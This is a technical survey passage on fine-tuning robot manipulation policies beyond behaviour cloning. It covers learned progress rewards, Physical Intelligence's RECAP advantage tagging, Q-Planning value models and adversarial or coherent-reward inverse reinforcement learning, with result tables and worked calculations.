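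On the real robots, extra demonstrations did not help. Quadrupling them left the clone at 62%, compared with 63% before, according to the project page for *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*. The 15% practice figure on that page is relative to the smaller dataset and represents the same amount of practice as the 3% in the table.

Better-chosen demonstrations might still have helped. The extra ones came from the same general collection, and about half showed other tasks. The researchers did not try fine-tuning the clone on block-to-block demonstrations alone, or on expert corrections of its mistakes.

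Each real run took about 20 hours, spread over five days, on three or four robots. One person watched all of them, put back blocks that had fallen off the table and reshuffled the blocks every few minutes. This is much less work than recording demonstrations, which takes one person per robot, but the robots could not have practised alone. The tasks were also short, with nearly all demonstrations lasting under 100 steps, or 20 seconds at five commands per second.

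Ghasemipour and colleagues do not say who or what counted the successes on the real robots. The operators gave the models no success labels, and the frozen model's output determined when an attempt counted as a success. If the reported rates also come from that model, some of the gain could reflect failed attempts that it misclassified as successes. Such errors are unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because the gains were similar in the simulator, where success can be checked from the blocks' positions.

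### Inserting a peg

The second test used a simulated two-armed robot called Aloha. The left arm picks up a socket, and the right arm picks up a peg and inserts it into the socket. This is harder for the policy, which has to output 70 numbers at a time (five future commands for each of 14 joints and grippers).

A policy that learned from 5,000 demonstrations and then practised for 2,500 episodes did better than a policy trained only by imitation on 10,000 demonstrations, and about as well as one trained on 15,000. However, people recorded only 800 demonstrations. The larger datasets were successful attempts by a small policy trained on those 800, so they contained many more examples but no additional human skill to copy.

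The learned reward was also not enough on its own. The cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the researchers added a small bonus whenever the simulator detected that it had. A real robot would need a sensor or a person to provide this signal. The researchers also built a physical copy of the task, and their clones performed reasonably well on it, but the researchers had to end the project before completing a practice run.

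As with InstructGPT, loss on held-out demonstrations predicted performance poorly. The clone with the lowest loss rarely succeeded. Training it for at least ten times as long made it much better, even though the loss rose.

### Pretraining and unfamiliar tasks

To test how much the reward depends on what PaLI learned from the web, the researchers compared three reward models. One started from PaLI, one from vision and language models pretrained separately, and one from random parameters. Clones that started from the last two were far worse than PaLI's, so the researchers started every policy in this test from PaLI and varied only the reward model.

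With 10% or 20% of the demonstrations, the randomly initialised reward model gave erratic results and hardly any improvement. The PaLI reward model worked best at every dataset size. With 20% of the demonstrations, it produced better policies than the separately pretrained models did with 80%. Pretraining therefore helps the reward model a lot, as well as the policy.

Practice also helps when the surroundings change. A model trained only on real robots succeeded 22% of the time in the simulator, and practice there raised this to 59%, about the same as a clone trained on 80% of the simulator demonstrations. Engineers usually need the opposite, a robot that trains in simulation and then works in the real world. Ghasemipour and colleagues expect their method to help with that too, but did not test it.

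In the hardest test, the robot had to push a plastic banana, instead of blocks, to different parts of the table. The demonstrations had included no bananas. A badly aimed push makes a banana spin instead of moving it forward, and over eight hours the robot learned to push from the middle or the tips. Its success rate rose from 63% to 85%. This is good evidence that practice can teach a new way of pushing, although the robot was still pushing things around the same table and had already practised with blocks.

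### Mistakes that demonstrations leave out

Success rates can peak and then fall as practice continues. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect that the robots overoptimise the reward, and call for better ways to decide when to stop. Luo and colleagues note in their survey that data from robots' own attempts often brings modest gains that level off, and sometimes makes performance worse.

A frozen reward model is also unreliable for failures that the demonstrations don't contain, and people make few mistakes while demonstrating a task. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, labelled every error in 1,953 demonstrations of parcel handling and found 18, totalling 15 seconds in more than five hours of work. The peg datasets were unusual because the small policy that produced them made mistakes and had plenty of time to recover from them. This is probably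 one reason the estimate rose, as it should, when the peg fell.

Many other reward models predict what fraction of the demonstration has passed. This makes fast and slow demonstrations comparable, but it assumes that progress rises steadily with time. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cup that slips from the gripper while the robot lifts it to a shelf. A model trained only on elapsed time may keep predicting rising progress, and so reward the actions that made the cup fall. Developers often add demonstrations played backwards to teach the model that progress can drop, but a reversed video of a careful lift does not show a dropped cup.

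Nie and colleagues had annotators mark where real attempts stalled, lost progress or recovered. Annotators can't easily say how much progress an attempt has kept after a cup falls, but it is clearly less than just before. The model therefore learns only how such moments rank by progress, and uses elapsed time in smooth successful attempts to set the scale. During practice, the robot receives the ordinary reward for completing the task plus $\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$, where $p$ is the predicted progress. In theory, this added term can speed up training without changing which policy is best, because it has the form that Ng and colleagues showed to be safe.

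On three precise insertion tasks, real robots reached an average success rate of 60% after 30 minutes of training with this reward. They reached 38% with Robometer, a general-purpose robot reward model, and 23% with the completion reward alone. On three easier tasks, where the robots started from a cloned policy, the average success rates were 90%, 82% and 67%.

At NVIDIA, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, divide long tasks into subtasks. If a robot has completed $k$ of $K$ subtasks and a fraction $p$ of the next one, its progress is

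$$P = \frac{k+p}{K}$$

A robot halfway through the seventh of nine steps in assembling a model aeroplane scores 6.5/9. If it drops the screw, the score falls only to 6/9, because the first six steps are still done. Annotators mark where subtasks end and where the robot fumbles or loses progress. Marking these points took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes for assigning progress scores directly. On two assembly tasks that take three to five minutes, behaviour cloning that gave more weight to actions with rising progress did better than ordinary behaviour cloning on the same data.

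A general vision-language model can also score progress without any robot training. The method in *TOPReward* (2026) prompts such a model to judge whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, 2026). Behavior cloning weighted by these scores succeeded in up to 10 of 10 attempts on tasks where ordinary behavior cloning succeeded in 7.

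Small trials like this are common. In *DenseReward* (2026), adding a learned progress reward to reinforcement learning raised the number of successes in 10 attempts from 6 to 8 on one real task and from 4 to 7 on another. Either difference could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues caution that a better policy doesn't prove the reward measures progress accurately, because the result also depends on the learning algorithm, the policy and how people reset the scene.

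### SARM2: labelling the clone's own mistakes

In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected human labels on the clone's own attempts, but only once. Their reward model, SARM2, has two main parts. The first recognises which of 21 basic actions the robot is performing, such as grabbing, folding or inserting. They trained it on 66 hours of labelled clips from recordings of 100 tasks, with about three hours for each action and three for everything else.

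The second part learned from demonstrations of ten tasks to predict what fraction of the episode remains. Its target is $-(T-t)/T$, where $t$ is the time elapsed and $T$ is the length of the episode, so the target a quarter of the way through is −0.75. (The robot policy π*0.6 also trains with a target of this kind.) The recognised action determines which of several small networks make the prediction, because folding and inserting look very different as they progress. Training on reversed clips makes the model less likely to rely on elapsed time alone.

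Chen and colleagues tested the system on folding shorts and wiping a whiteboard, with real two-armed robots:

1. They fine-tuned a pretrained vision-language-action model on 20 hours of demonstrations for the shorts and 10 hours for the whiteboard.
2. They scored the same demonstrations with SARM2 and applied reinforcement learning to them, without any practice.
3. They recorded about 100 attempts by the original clone for each task. Annotators labelled each segment as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake, and gave the attempt a final progress value. This took two to three hours per task. The researchers then updated SARM2 on these labels, mixed with some of its original training data.
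4. The robot practised in rounds of 50 to 100 attempts. SARM2 scored them, and the researchers updated the policy. The reward model received no further human labels, but an operator still reset the scene.

The labelled attempts came from the original clone because it was the weakest policy and made the widest range of mistakes. In some attempts, for example, it held the whiteboard by the lower bar of its stand, which no demonstrator had done, so the board tilted with every wipe. The board still got cleaner, but annotators labelled the movement as adjustment, with zero reward, and the robot stopped doing it after practice.

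The second stage keeps the cloned policy frozen and trains a small network to correct its actions, with a penalty on large corrections. The robot also generates four candidate action sequences at each decision and executes the one with the highest value under a learned value function. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this selection rather than from better candidates.

| Training | Shorts laid flat | Crumpled shorts | Whiteboard |
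|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1/12 | 0/12 | 4/20 |
| Cloning weighted by SARM2's scores | 6/12 | 5/12 | 10/20 |
| Reinforcement learning on demonstrations with SARM2 | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Three rounds of practice, success or failure as the only reward | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Three rounds of practice, Robometer fine-tuned on the same labels | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| Three rounds of practice with SARM2 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

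The abstract reports that success rose from 58% to 100% on shorts and from 50% to 90% on the whiteboard. The starting figures are for the policy in the third row, which had already been through reinforcement learning on the demonstrations. The plain clone succeeded only 8% of the time on shorts and 20% on the whiteboard. For shorts laid flat, more than half of the total improvement came before the robot practised at all, and weighted cloning did nearly as well as reinforcement learning on the demonstrations. So even before practice, the learned reward helped by picking out the useful parts of uneven demonstrations.

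Success rates with SARM2 rose in every round. Over the three rounds, practice added an average of 14 percentage points per round for flat shorts, 11 for crumpled shorts and 13 for the whiteboard. Each test had only 12 or 20 attempts, so the exact gains are uncertain. The comparison with Robometer suggests that a more accurate reward model helps, but the gap of two successes on flat shorts is too small to show much by itself.

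The value function learned from both SARM2's scores and a separate success-or-failure reward for each episode. Chen and colleagues don't explain who or what provided the success-or-failure reward during the supposedly label-free rounds. When training used only demonstrations, combining the two rewards worked at least as well as using SARM2's scores alone on every task.

Crumpled shorts remained difficult because the robot first had to flatten them, often over several attempts. SARM2 could not reliably detect whether each attempt had made the cloth flatter, so its reward was noisy or barely changed during this stage. Chen and colleagues conclude that for very complex tasks like this one, training on a large set of consistent, high-quality demonstrations may still be most effective.

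## Laundry, boxes and espresso: a learned value function that grades robot actions

Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to score a robot's progress from images. The robotics company Physical Intelligence instead has people judge whether each attempt succeeded, then trains a model to estimate which actions contributed to success or failure. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used this method, called RECAP, to teach two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

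RECAP differs from the basic two-stage method in several ways. It computes the reward from a person's verdict with a fixed formula instead of learning it. It does learn a value function, which turns that verdict into grades for individual actions. It then improves the policy by supervised learning on recorded actions, without a policy gradient. The new data also includes corrections by human experts, which serve as further demonstrations, so the improvement does not come from practice alone.

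### From a verdict to a grade for each action

After each attempt, a person labels it a success or a failure. The reward at step $t$ of an attempt that ends at step $T$ is then

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large penalty. In a successful attempt, the return from any moment is minus the number of steps left, which is what Ghasemipour and colleagues trained their model to predict from demonstrations. RECAP's value function also learns from failed attempts.

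The value function is a vision-language model with 670 million parameters. It receives the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict the return that followed in the recording. The researchers scale the returns by the length of the longest attempt at each task, so that they lie between −1 and 0, and divide this range into 201 bins. The model assigns a probability to each bin, and the value is the average of the bins weighted by these probabilities.

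Suppose half of the recorded attempts that passed through a situation succeeded, with a scaled return of −0.3, and the other half failed, with a return of −1. The value of that situation is −0.65. If the robot moves on to a situation from which 90% of attempts succeed just as quickly, the value rises to −0.37.

This lets the value function trace a late failure back to its cause. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee. A robot that picks it up at the wrong angle may not have trouble until it tries to fit the basket into the machine. If attempts with that grip usually fail, the value drops as soon as the robot picks up the portafilter that way.

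The robot outputs its commands in short sequences called *action chunks*. To grade one, the training program compares the value at the start with the value $N$ steps later:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

The first version of *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) sets $N$ to 50 steps for this stage, or one second at 50 commands per second. Suppose the unscaled value function predicts 3,000 more steps. If it predicts 2,900 one second later, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If the robot has dropped a sleeve and the prediction has risen to 3,400, the advantage is −450.

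The program then tags each action "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, the clone was already reliable but slow, so they reduced the positive share to about 10%, which limited the tag to the most efficient stretches. The tag doesn't record the size of the advantage, so the policy receives the same tag for a slightly good action as for an excellent one.

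### Training with the tag

The policy, π∗0.6, is a vision-language-action model. It combines Google's Gemma 3 model, with 4 billion parameters, and a network of 860 million parameters that produces the movements. Training goes as follows:

1. The value function and then the policy train on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. The policy learns to imitate every action, with the action's tag as an extra input. About 30% of the data gets a positive tag. This is *offline* reinforcement learning, because it uses only existing recordings.
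2. The policy trains on demonstrations of one target task, all with positive tags. This is ordinary behavioural cloning, and it produces the policy that starts practising.
3. The robot attempts the task and people label the results. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake.
4. The value function trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
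5. The policy trains on the same data with updated tags. The expert's corrections always get a positive tag, whatever the value function predicts.

The researchers can repeat steps 3 to 5. Each time, they start from the models produced in step 1, because continuing from the previous round's models risks gradual drift. The demonstrations also stay in the training data. A round of training takes about 200 hours on average on one H100 processor, with a range of 20 to 520 hours.

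If the policy just imitated its own attempts, it would learn to repeat its mistakes. The tags let it learn from a clumsy fold without becoming more likely to repeat it, because the program always sets the tag to positive when the policy runs. The value function is not needed then, so the method does not slow the robot down.

Bayes' rule gives the policy that results. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, and $I$ for a positive tag:

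$$\pi(a \mid o, I) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\,\frac{P(I \mid o, a)}{P(I \mid o)}$$

Suppose the recorded attempts used a side grip 80% of the time and a top grip 20%, and that 25% of the side grips and 75% of the top grips got a positive tag. With the tag set to positive, the policy uses the top grip with probability 0.15/(0.20 + 0.15), or 43%.

The formula resembles the optimal policy under a KL penalty, except that the chance of a positive tag replaces the exponential of the reward. In theory, if the advantages are accurate, this reweighting never makes the policy worse than the policy that generated the data. As with the KL penalty, an action that never appears in the data keeps a probability of zero.

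The researchers leave out the tag 30% of the time during training, so the model can also act without it. By comparing the model's outputs with and without the tag, they can push it further towards actions with positive tags. In the example, squaring the chance of a positive tag would raise the top grip's probability to 69%. They used a moderate push where it helped, but a strong one could make the robot's movements too aggressive.

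### Why the method avoids policy gradients

A policy gradient needs a policy whose log-probabilities are easy to compute, such as the token-based model of Ghasemipour and colleagues. π∗0.6 instead controls the robot through *flow matching*, which starts from random noise and shifts it in several small steps until it forms an action chunk. During training, the network receives a recorded chunk mixed with noise and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the chunk. The network never outputs the probability of the finished chunk.

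Researchers can approximate that probability, but RECAP doesn't need it. RECAP trains the policy with the usual flow-matching loss and adds one piece of text to the policy's input.

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two alternatives on T-shirts and shorts, using the same robot data. The alternatives were PPO with approximate probabilities and *advantage-weighted regression*, which is behavioural cloning that gives more weight to high-advantage actions. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP and showed little or no improvement over the clone. The policy trained with advantage-weighted regression succeeded reasonably often but was slow.

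The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tags. Both alternatives started from π0.6, an earlier model whose pretraining used no tags, so some of the gap may come from the different starting point. PPO also works best with fresh attempts from the current policy, but here it learned from stored ones. The researchers had to restrict its updates severely to keep training stable.

A policy can receive information other than advantages about the quality of its data. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a later model, π0.7, instead takes descriptions of the recorded episode and images of intermediate goals as inputs.

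### Results on each task

Annotators rated each attempt on several criteria, such as the quality of a fold or damage to a box, and the researchers combined these ratings into a verdict of success or failure. They also measured *throughput*, the number of successes per hour, which depends on both speed and reliability.

The table compares the final policy with the clone from step 2. The attempts are the ones the researchers collected for further training.

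| Task and time limit | Attempts collected | Throughput | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 without corrections | About 50% higher | Above 90% after the first round |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 seconds | 450 without corrections, 287 with | More than doubled | Failures roughly halved, but success still below 90% |
| Double espresso, 200 seconds | One round: 414 without corrections, 429 with | More than doubled | Failures roughly halved, with success above 90% |
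| Box assembly, 600 seconds | Two rounds, each with 600 without corrections and 360 with | Fell in the first round, doubled in the second | About 90% for folding and for labelling the box |

The clone in this comparison had already had the tagged pretraining, so the table shows what the new robot data added. RECAP also did much better than π0.6, which had learned only by imitation. But that version of π0.6 had no extra training on the target task, so it was a weaker baseline than the clone.

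According to the announcement, the success rate for espresso also more than doubled. This is a stronger claim than the paper's, which is only that failures fell by about half, or slightly more. If success had doubled to 90%, for example, failures would have fallen from 55% to 10%. The paper's figure is the safer one to use.

Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round even though the robot succeeded more often. Amin and colleagues concluded that such a long task needs more data before throughput improves. Most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

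The researchers also tested whether RECAP could remove one specific mistake. They laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the clone often folded it wrongly, and counted an attempt as a success only if the collar was centred and facing upwards at the end. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. This shows that a modest amount of data can fix a known fault, although the test used only one shirt in one starting position.

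The robots also ran for long periods outside these tests. One made espresso for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours, and a third assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs suggest that the policies can keep going after small mistakes, but they are weaker evidence of reliability than the measured success rates. The researchers measured each policy in the same setting where they had collected its new data, so the gains might be smaller elsewhere.

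### Practice or corrections?

Training on the experts' corrections is a form of DAgger, and it would probably improve a clone even without a value function. For espresso, slightly more than half of the new attempts included corrections.

The clearest evidence that practice helps comes from the task with T-shirts and shorts. Throughput rose by about 50% even though the robot learned only from its own attempts and people's judgments of them. By then the policy was almost as fast as the person who had recorded the demonstrations, so it was hard for people to give useful corrections.

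Amin and colleagues also trained a policy for this task on only demonstrations and corrections, leaving out the robot's own attempts. It did worse than the full method. However, the first version of the paper describes the data for this task as free of corrections, so the comparison may be little more than one between training with and without practice. The result is evidence that practice helps on this task, but it doesn't show how practice compares with a large set of corrections.

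That comparison matters most for espresso and varied laundry, which showed the main reported gains. The researchers say that whether practice or corrections help more depends on the task and that using both generally works best, but they give no separate figures for these two tasks. Corrections may account for much of the gain there.

It is also unclear whether the collar test used corrections. The first version of the paper describes the test as reinforcement learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes collected for it, alongside about 1,000 of the robot's own attempts. The researchers may have collected the corrections without using them in the reported run. The 2026 version again describes the policy as learning entirely from the robot's own attempts.

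Physical Intelligence expects corrections and practice to help in different ways. An expert can fix a large mistake or show the robot something it would not have tried, but has trouble improving the robot's speed or the fine details of its movements, which practice should improve. The faster T-shirt folding fits this explanation. People still had to judge the attempts, provide corrections and reset the scene.

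### Tests outside the company

Physical Intelligence developed, trained and tested π∗0.6 itself. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compares RECAP with a method built around recovery from mistakes. It reports that no official code or trained models were available when it was submitted, and its comparison used an open reproduction from a project called RLinf, adapted to a different robot. The comparison covers only the tagged training on a fixed amount of data, without repeated practice, and the paper cautions against treating either method as the winner.

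Researchers have also changed the method when using it as a baseline. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a paper on training across 96 robots, uses a version with a separate value function for each task and dedicated tokens in place of the words in the tag. Results for such a baseline may therefore differ from the original system's.

A student project tested the tags on Ψ0, an open model for humanoid robots. The simulated robot had to bend down and pick up an object. The students collected 500 attempts from a clone that succeeded 36% of the time, trained a small value function on them, and tagged the best 30% of decisions as high-advantage. They then trained Ψ0 on these attempts alone.

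| Policy | Success in 500 tests |
|---|---|
| Trained on the attempts without tags | 18.2% |
| Trained with tags, run with the low tag | 21.5% |
| Trained with tags, run with the high tag | 30.8% |
| Clone that produced the attempts | 36.0% |
| Clone trained for longer on the same demonstrations | 48.6% |

Changing only the tag raised the success rate by nine points, so the policy had learned to use it. But even with the high tag, the policy did worse than the clone that had supplied its data. The experiment tested only part of RECAP, which also keeps the expert demonstrations in the training data and can repeat the process. The students left the demonstrations out to compare training with and without tags on the same data. The result supports the tagging mechanism, but not the claim that the whole method improves on cloning.

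The value function may also be a weak point. O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026) argue in *DistAL* that with rewards based only on success and failure, it can judge a situation only by how far along the task appears to be. A neat half-folded shirt and a crooked one could then get similar values. *DistAL* adds a reward based on distances between a network's internal representations of situations, and reports a more informative value function and higher success rates.

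### Q-Planning: choosing among the clone's proposals

RECAP retrains the whole policy after each round. Q-Planning, the method in *Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), instead leaves the cloned policy unchanged and trains only a separate value model with about 1 billion parameters. It uses this model to choose among the actions the cloned policy proposes while the robot is working.

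RECAP's value function grades situations, so it can only judge an action after seeing what followed. The model in Q-Planning also receives the proposed action chunk and estimates its value before the robot moves. The reward is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. For a chunk of $H$ commands, written $c_t$, the model trains towards

$$Q(o_t, c_t) \approx \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^H Q(o_{t+H}, c_{t+H})$$

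Q-Planning avoids the inflated estimates that Q-learning produced on the Atari demonstrations, because $c_{t+H}$ is the next chunk from the recording rather than the one with the highest estimate. It also treats 32 commands as one action, so information about success has to pass through far fewer steps to reach the start of an attempt.

The value model first trains on the same successful demonstrations as the clone. Each round of practice adds the robot's successes and failures to the training data, but half of every batch still comes from the demonstrations. A clone could not safely imitate the failures, but the value model can learn from them that certain chunks lead to a return of zero.

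At each decision, the clone proposes 32 or 64 chunks. The robot carries out their weighted average, with weights proportional to $e^{Q/\lambda}$. Best-of-n in language models instead keeps only the top-scoring answer.

| Test | Clone | With value model, before practice | After practice | Cloning only the successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, ten simulated tasks | 90% | 93% | 99% | 93.5% |
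| RoboTwin, 47 simulated two-armed tasks | 83.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% | – |
| Stacking cups, real robot | 40% | 65% | 90% | 55% |
| Putting a card in a wallet, real robot | 25% | 40% | 80% | 30% |

The simulated robots practised for ten rounds of 100 attempts per task, or 47,000 attempts on RoboTwin. The real robots started from 100 demonstrations per task and made only 100 attempts, in five rounds of 20. Giridhar and colleagues describe this as improvement without human intervention, but people reset the scene and labelled every attempt. Each success rate comes from one round of 20 attempts, so 90% means 18 successes. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the gains over the clone are too large to be mostly luck.

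For cup stacking, half of the 50-point gain came before any practice. This is surprising because the value model had seen only successful demonstrations by then and could have learned little about failure. The averaging itself may have helped. The researchers set λ to 1 and the values lie between 0 and 1, so the best proposal gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the worst. The robot therefore follows nearly a plain average of the clone's proposals, which would smooth out random errors. They do not report a test with equal weights, which would have shown how much the value model contributed.

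If half of the proposals pass to the left of a cup and half to the right, their average may run into it. In the LIBERO-10 test, though, the weighted average did better than carrying out only the highest-valued proposal, which levelled off at 95%. With 20 attempts at each of the ten tasks, the difference between 95% and 99% is eight attempts.

Because the clone never changes, practice can't damage what it has learned, and removing the value model restores the original policy. But the robot must run the value model for every decision, while RECAP uses its value function only during training. Q-Planning also can't find a successful chunk unless the clone proposes it.

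## Robot fine-tuning with a reward inferred from the demonstrations

RECAP and Q-Planning both needed people to judge every attempt. *Inverse reinforcement learning* avoids this by inferring a reward from the demonstrations that the policy has already copied. It searches for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour scores better than the alternatives.

Many rewards fit the same demonstrations. For example, if every action earned zero reward, the demonstrator's behaviour would be optimal, but so would any other. Each method must therefore add an assumption that picks out a useful reward.

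### A classifier as the reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which the automatic labeling in the Atari work resembled. After each batch of attempts, GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the policy's actions from the demonstrator's, given the situation in which each action occurred. It then trains the policy on a reward calculated from the classifier's output.

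A common choice of reward is $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the probability the classifier gives to "demonstrator". Suppose an action in a given situation is three times as common in the demonstrations as in the robot's attempts. An ideal classifier then gives it 75%, for a reward of 1.39. An action three times as common in the robot's attempts gets 25% and a reward of 0.29. The policy shifts towards the first action until the frequencies match. At that point $D$ is 50% everywhere and the reward no longer distinguishes between actions.

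The frequencies include how often the robot reaches each situation, so the robot loses reward when it drifts away from the demonstrated situations. The cloning loss doesn't penalize this drift. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator (a trained program) with every number of demonstrations Ho and Ermon tried, while cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. But GAIL needed about as much practice as reinforcement learning with the true reward. Ho and Ermon expected GAIL to learn much faster if it started from a clone.

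### Losing the head start

Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020), in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, tested this on five simulated robots. The table shows average returns over three training runs.

| Robot | Clone | GAIL from scratch | Clone, then GAIL | GAIL with a fading cloning loss | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,967 | 2,733 | 1,238 | 3,942 | 4,067 |
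| HalfCheetah | −389 | 4,547 | 3,808 | 4,558 | 4,501 |
| Hopper | 1,776 | 3,036 | 14 | 3,554 | 3,593 |
| Reacher | −86.7 | −9.8 | −9.8 | −8.0 | −3.9 |
| Walker2d | 789 | 6,718 | 712 | 6,800 | 6,513 |

Cloning first never helped noticeably, and on three of the robots it led to a far worse policy than training from scratch. The hopper's final score was 14, about the same as with random movements. Jena and colleagues instead skipped the separate cloning stage and added the cloning loss to GAIL from the start, halving its weight every ten rounds (fifth column). This worked well on all five robots, so cloning the demonstrations was useful as long as it did not stop abruptly.

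Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) saw the same drop in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. They attributed it to the two networks that guide the policy, the classifier and the value function, which are both untrained when the second stage begins. Their outputs are essentially random, so the first updates push a good policy in arbitrary directions. By the time the networks have learned something, the policy has lost its head start. In most tasks the overall gain from cloning first was very small.

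This probably isn't the full explanation for Jena and colleagues' results, because they had already trained their classifier to tell the clone from the demonstrator. They suspected that pretrained networks sometimes learn less well in later training. However, Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *OLLIE*, eliminated the drop by training the classifier thoroughly on more than 100 of the clone's own attempts. Jena and colleagues may have trained theirs less, or their value function may have caused the drop. Yue and colleagues considered collecting that many attempts impractical, so their own method computes a matching classifier from recorded data.

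Keeping the cloning loss on can also cause a collapse if the original data is gone. Without that data, the loss in *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) applied only to a narrow set of the policy's own recent attempts. The policy forgot what it had learned, its actions became less varied, and the value function no longer had enough variety to learn from. Switching the loss off prevented this. The Atari and Playhouse agents avoided the problem because their training data always included the demonstrations.

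### A reward that already fits the clone

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, avoid the untrained classifier by calculating the reward from the clone itself. The derivation starts from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength α. Here the penalty is for moving away from a *prior* policy $p$, which chooses every action equally often. The optimal policy has the same form as the one for summaries, except that it has to take later rewards into account:

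$$\pi(a \mid s) = p(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}$$

$Q$ and $V$ are the usual expected returns, with future penalties subtracted. Taking logarithms gives $\alpha \log(\pi/p) = Q - V$. Since $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation $s'$,

$$\alpha \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$$

The right-hand side is the true reward plus a shaping term of the kind that Ng and colleagues proved harmless. If the demonstrator behaves like an optimal policy of this form, the left-hand side is therefore a usable reward, and nobody has to work out $r$. The demonstrator's exact probabilities are unknown, but the clone $\pi_0$ estimates them. Watson and colleagues call the result the *coherent reward*:

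$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha \log\frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose there are four possible actions, so the prior gives each a probability of 25%, and let α = 1. In a familiar situation, the clone gives one action 70% and the others 10% each. The reward is log(0.7/0.25) = 1.03 for the first action and −0.92 for each of the others. In an unfamiliar situation, the clone should give each action 25%, so every action's reward is 0.

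The clone is optimal for this reward whether or not the demonstrator was optimal for any reward. In the familiar situation, its average reward is 0.45 and its KL penalty is also 0.45. The average reward and penalty cancel in every situation, so all values are zero. The second stage therefore begins with a reward and a value function that both fit the clone, and neither pushes it away from what it has learned.

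Practice can't improve a clone that is already optimal, so Watson and colleagues weaken the penalty. At a strength of 0.1, the clone keeps about 0.40 per step in the familiar situation and still gets 0 in the unfamiliar one. Familiar situations are now worth more than unfamiliar ones, so the policy can learn through practice to return to them. In the actual experiments, training with this penalty diverged, so the researchers penalised moving away from the clone instead.

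This approach depends on the clone favoring no particular action in situations where it has no data. Ordinary networks often give confident outputs in unfamiliar situations, which would give high rewards to arbitrary actions. Watson and colleagues changed the last layers of the network so that its output returns approximately to the prior in those situations.

An experiment in a small artificial world with one goal and one forbidden square shows the benefit of training on the coherent reward. In calm conditions, the clone matched the demonstrator's return of 1.237. Under a random wind that was absent during training, the demonstrator had a return of 0.052, the clone 0.002, and the policy trained on the coherent reward 0.044. GAIL had a return of 0.043, so the coherent reward's only advantage over it in this test was simplicity. The experiment gave the algorithms the rules of the calm world,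 so they did not need to practise.

### Fine-tuning π0.5

Scherer and colleagues applied the coherent reward to π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. They fine-tuned the model on 200 demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks, then froze it. For five of the tasks, software had generated the 200 demonstrations from ten originals.

The researchers also trained a much smaller policy to clone the same demonstrations. The reward comes from this clone's probabilities, and only the small policy changes during practice. The robot carries out the average of the commands from π0.5 and the small policy. Earlier methods usually train the small policy to correct the large model's output. Here that produced a poor reward, probably because the small policy then learned π0.5's errors instead of the demonstrator's behaviour.

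The table gives median success rates over five training runs of about 500,000 steps. "Flat cost" is the closest comparison because it uses the same small policy and demonstrations. It differs in that it penalizes the robot for every step until it succeeds and has no KL penalty towards the clone. ResFit and Policy Decorator are earlier methods that train a correction to a frozen model.

| Task | π0.5 after cloning | Coherent reward | Flat cost | ResFit | Policy Decorator | π0.5 cloned on 2,000 demonstrations |
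|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | 96% | 82% | 96% | 96% | – |
| Coffee | 78% | 98% | 5% | 100% | 68% | 90% |
| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 80% | 10% | 94% | 76% | 76% |
| Threading | 14% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 78% | 2% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 54% |
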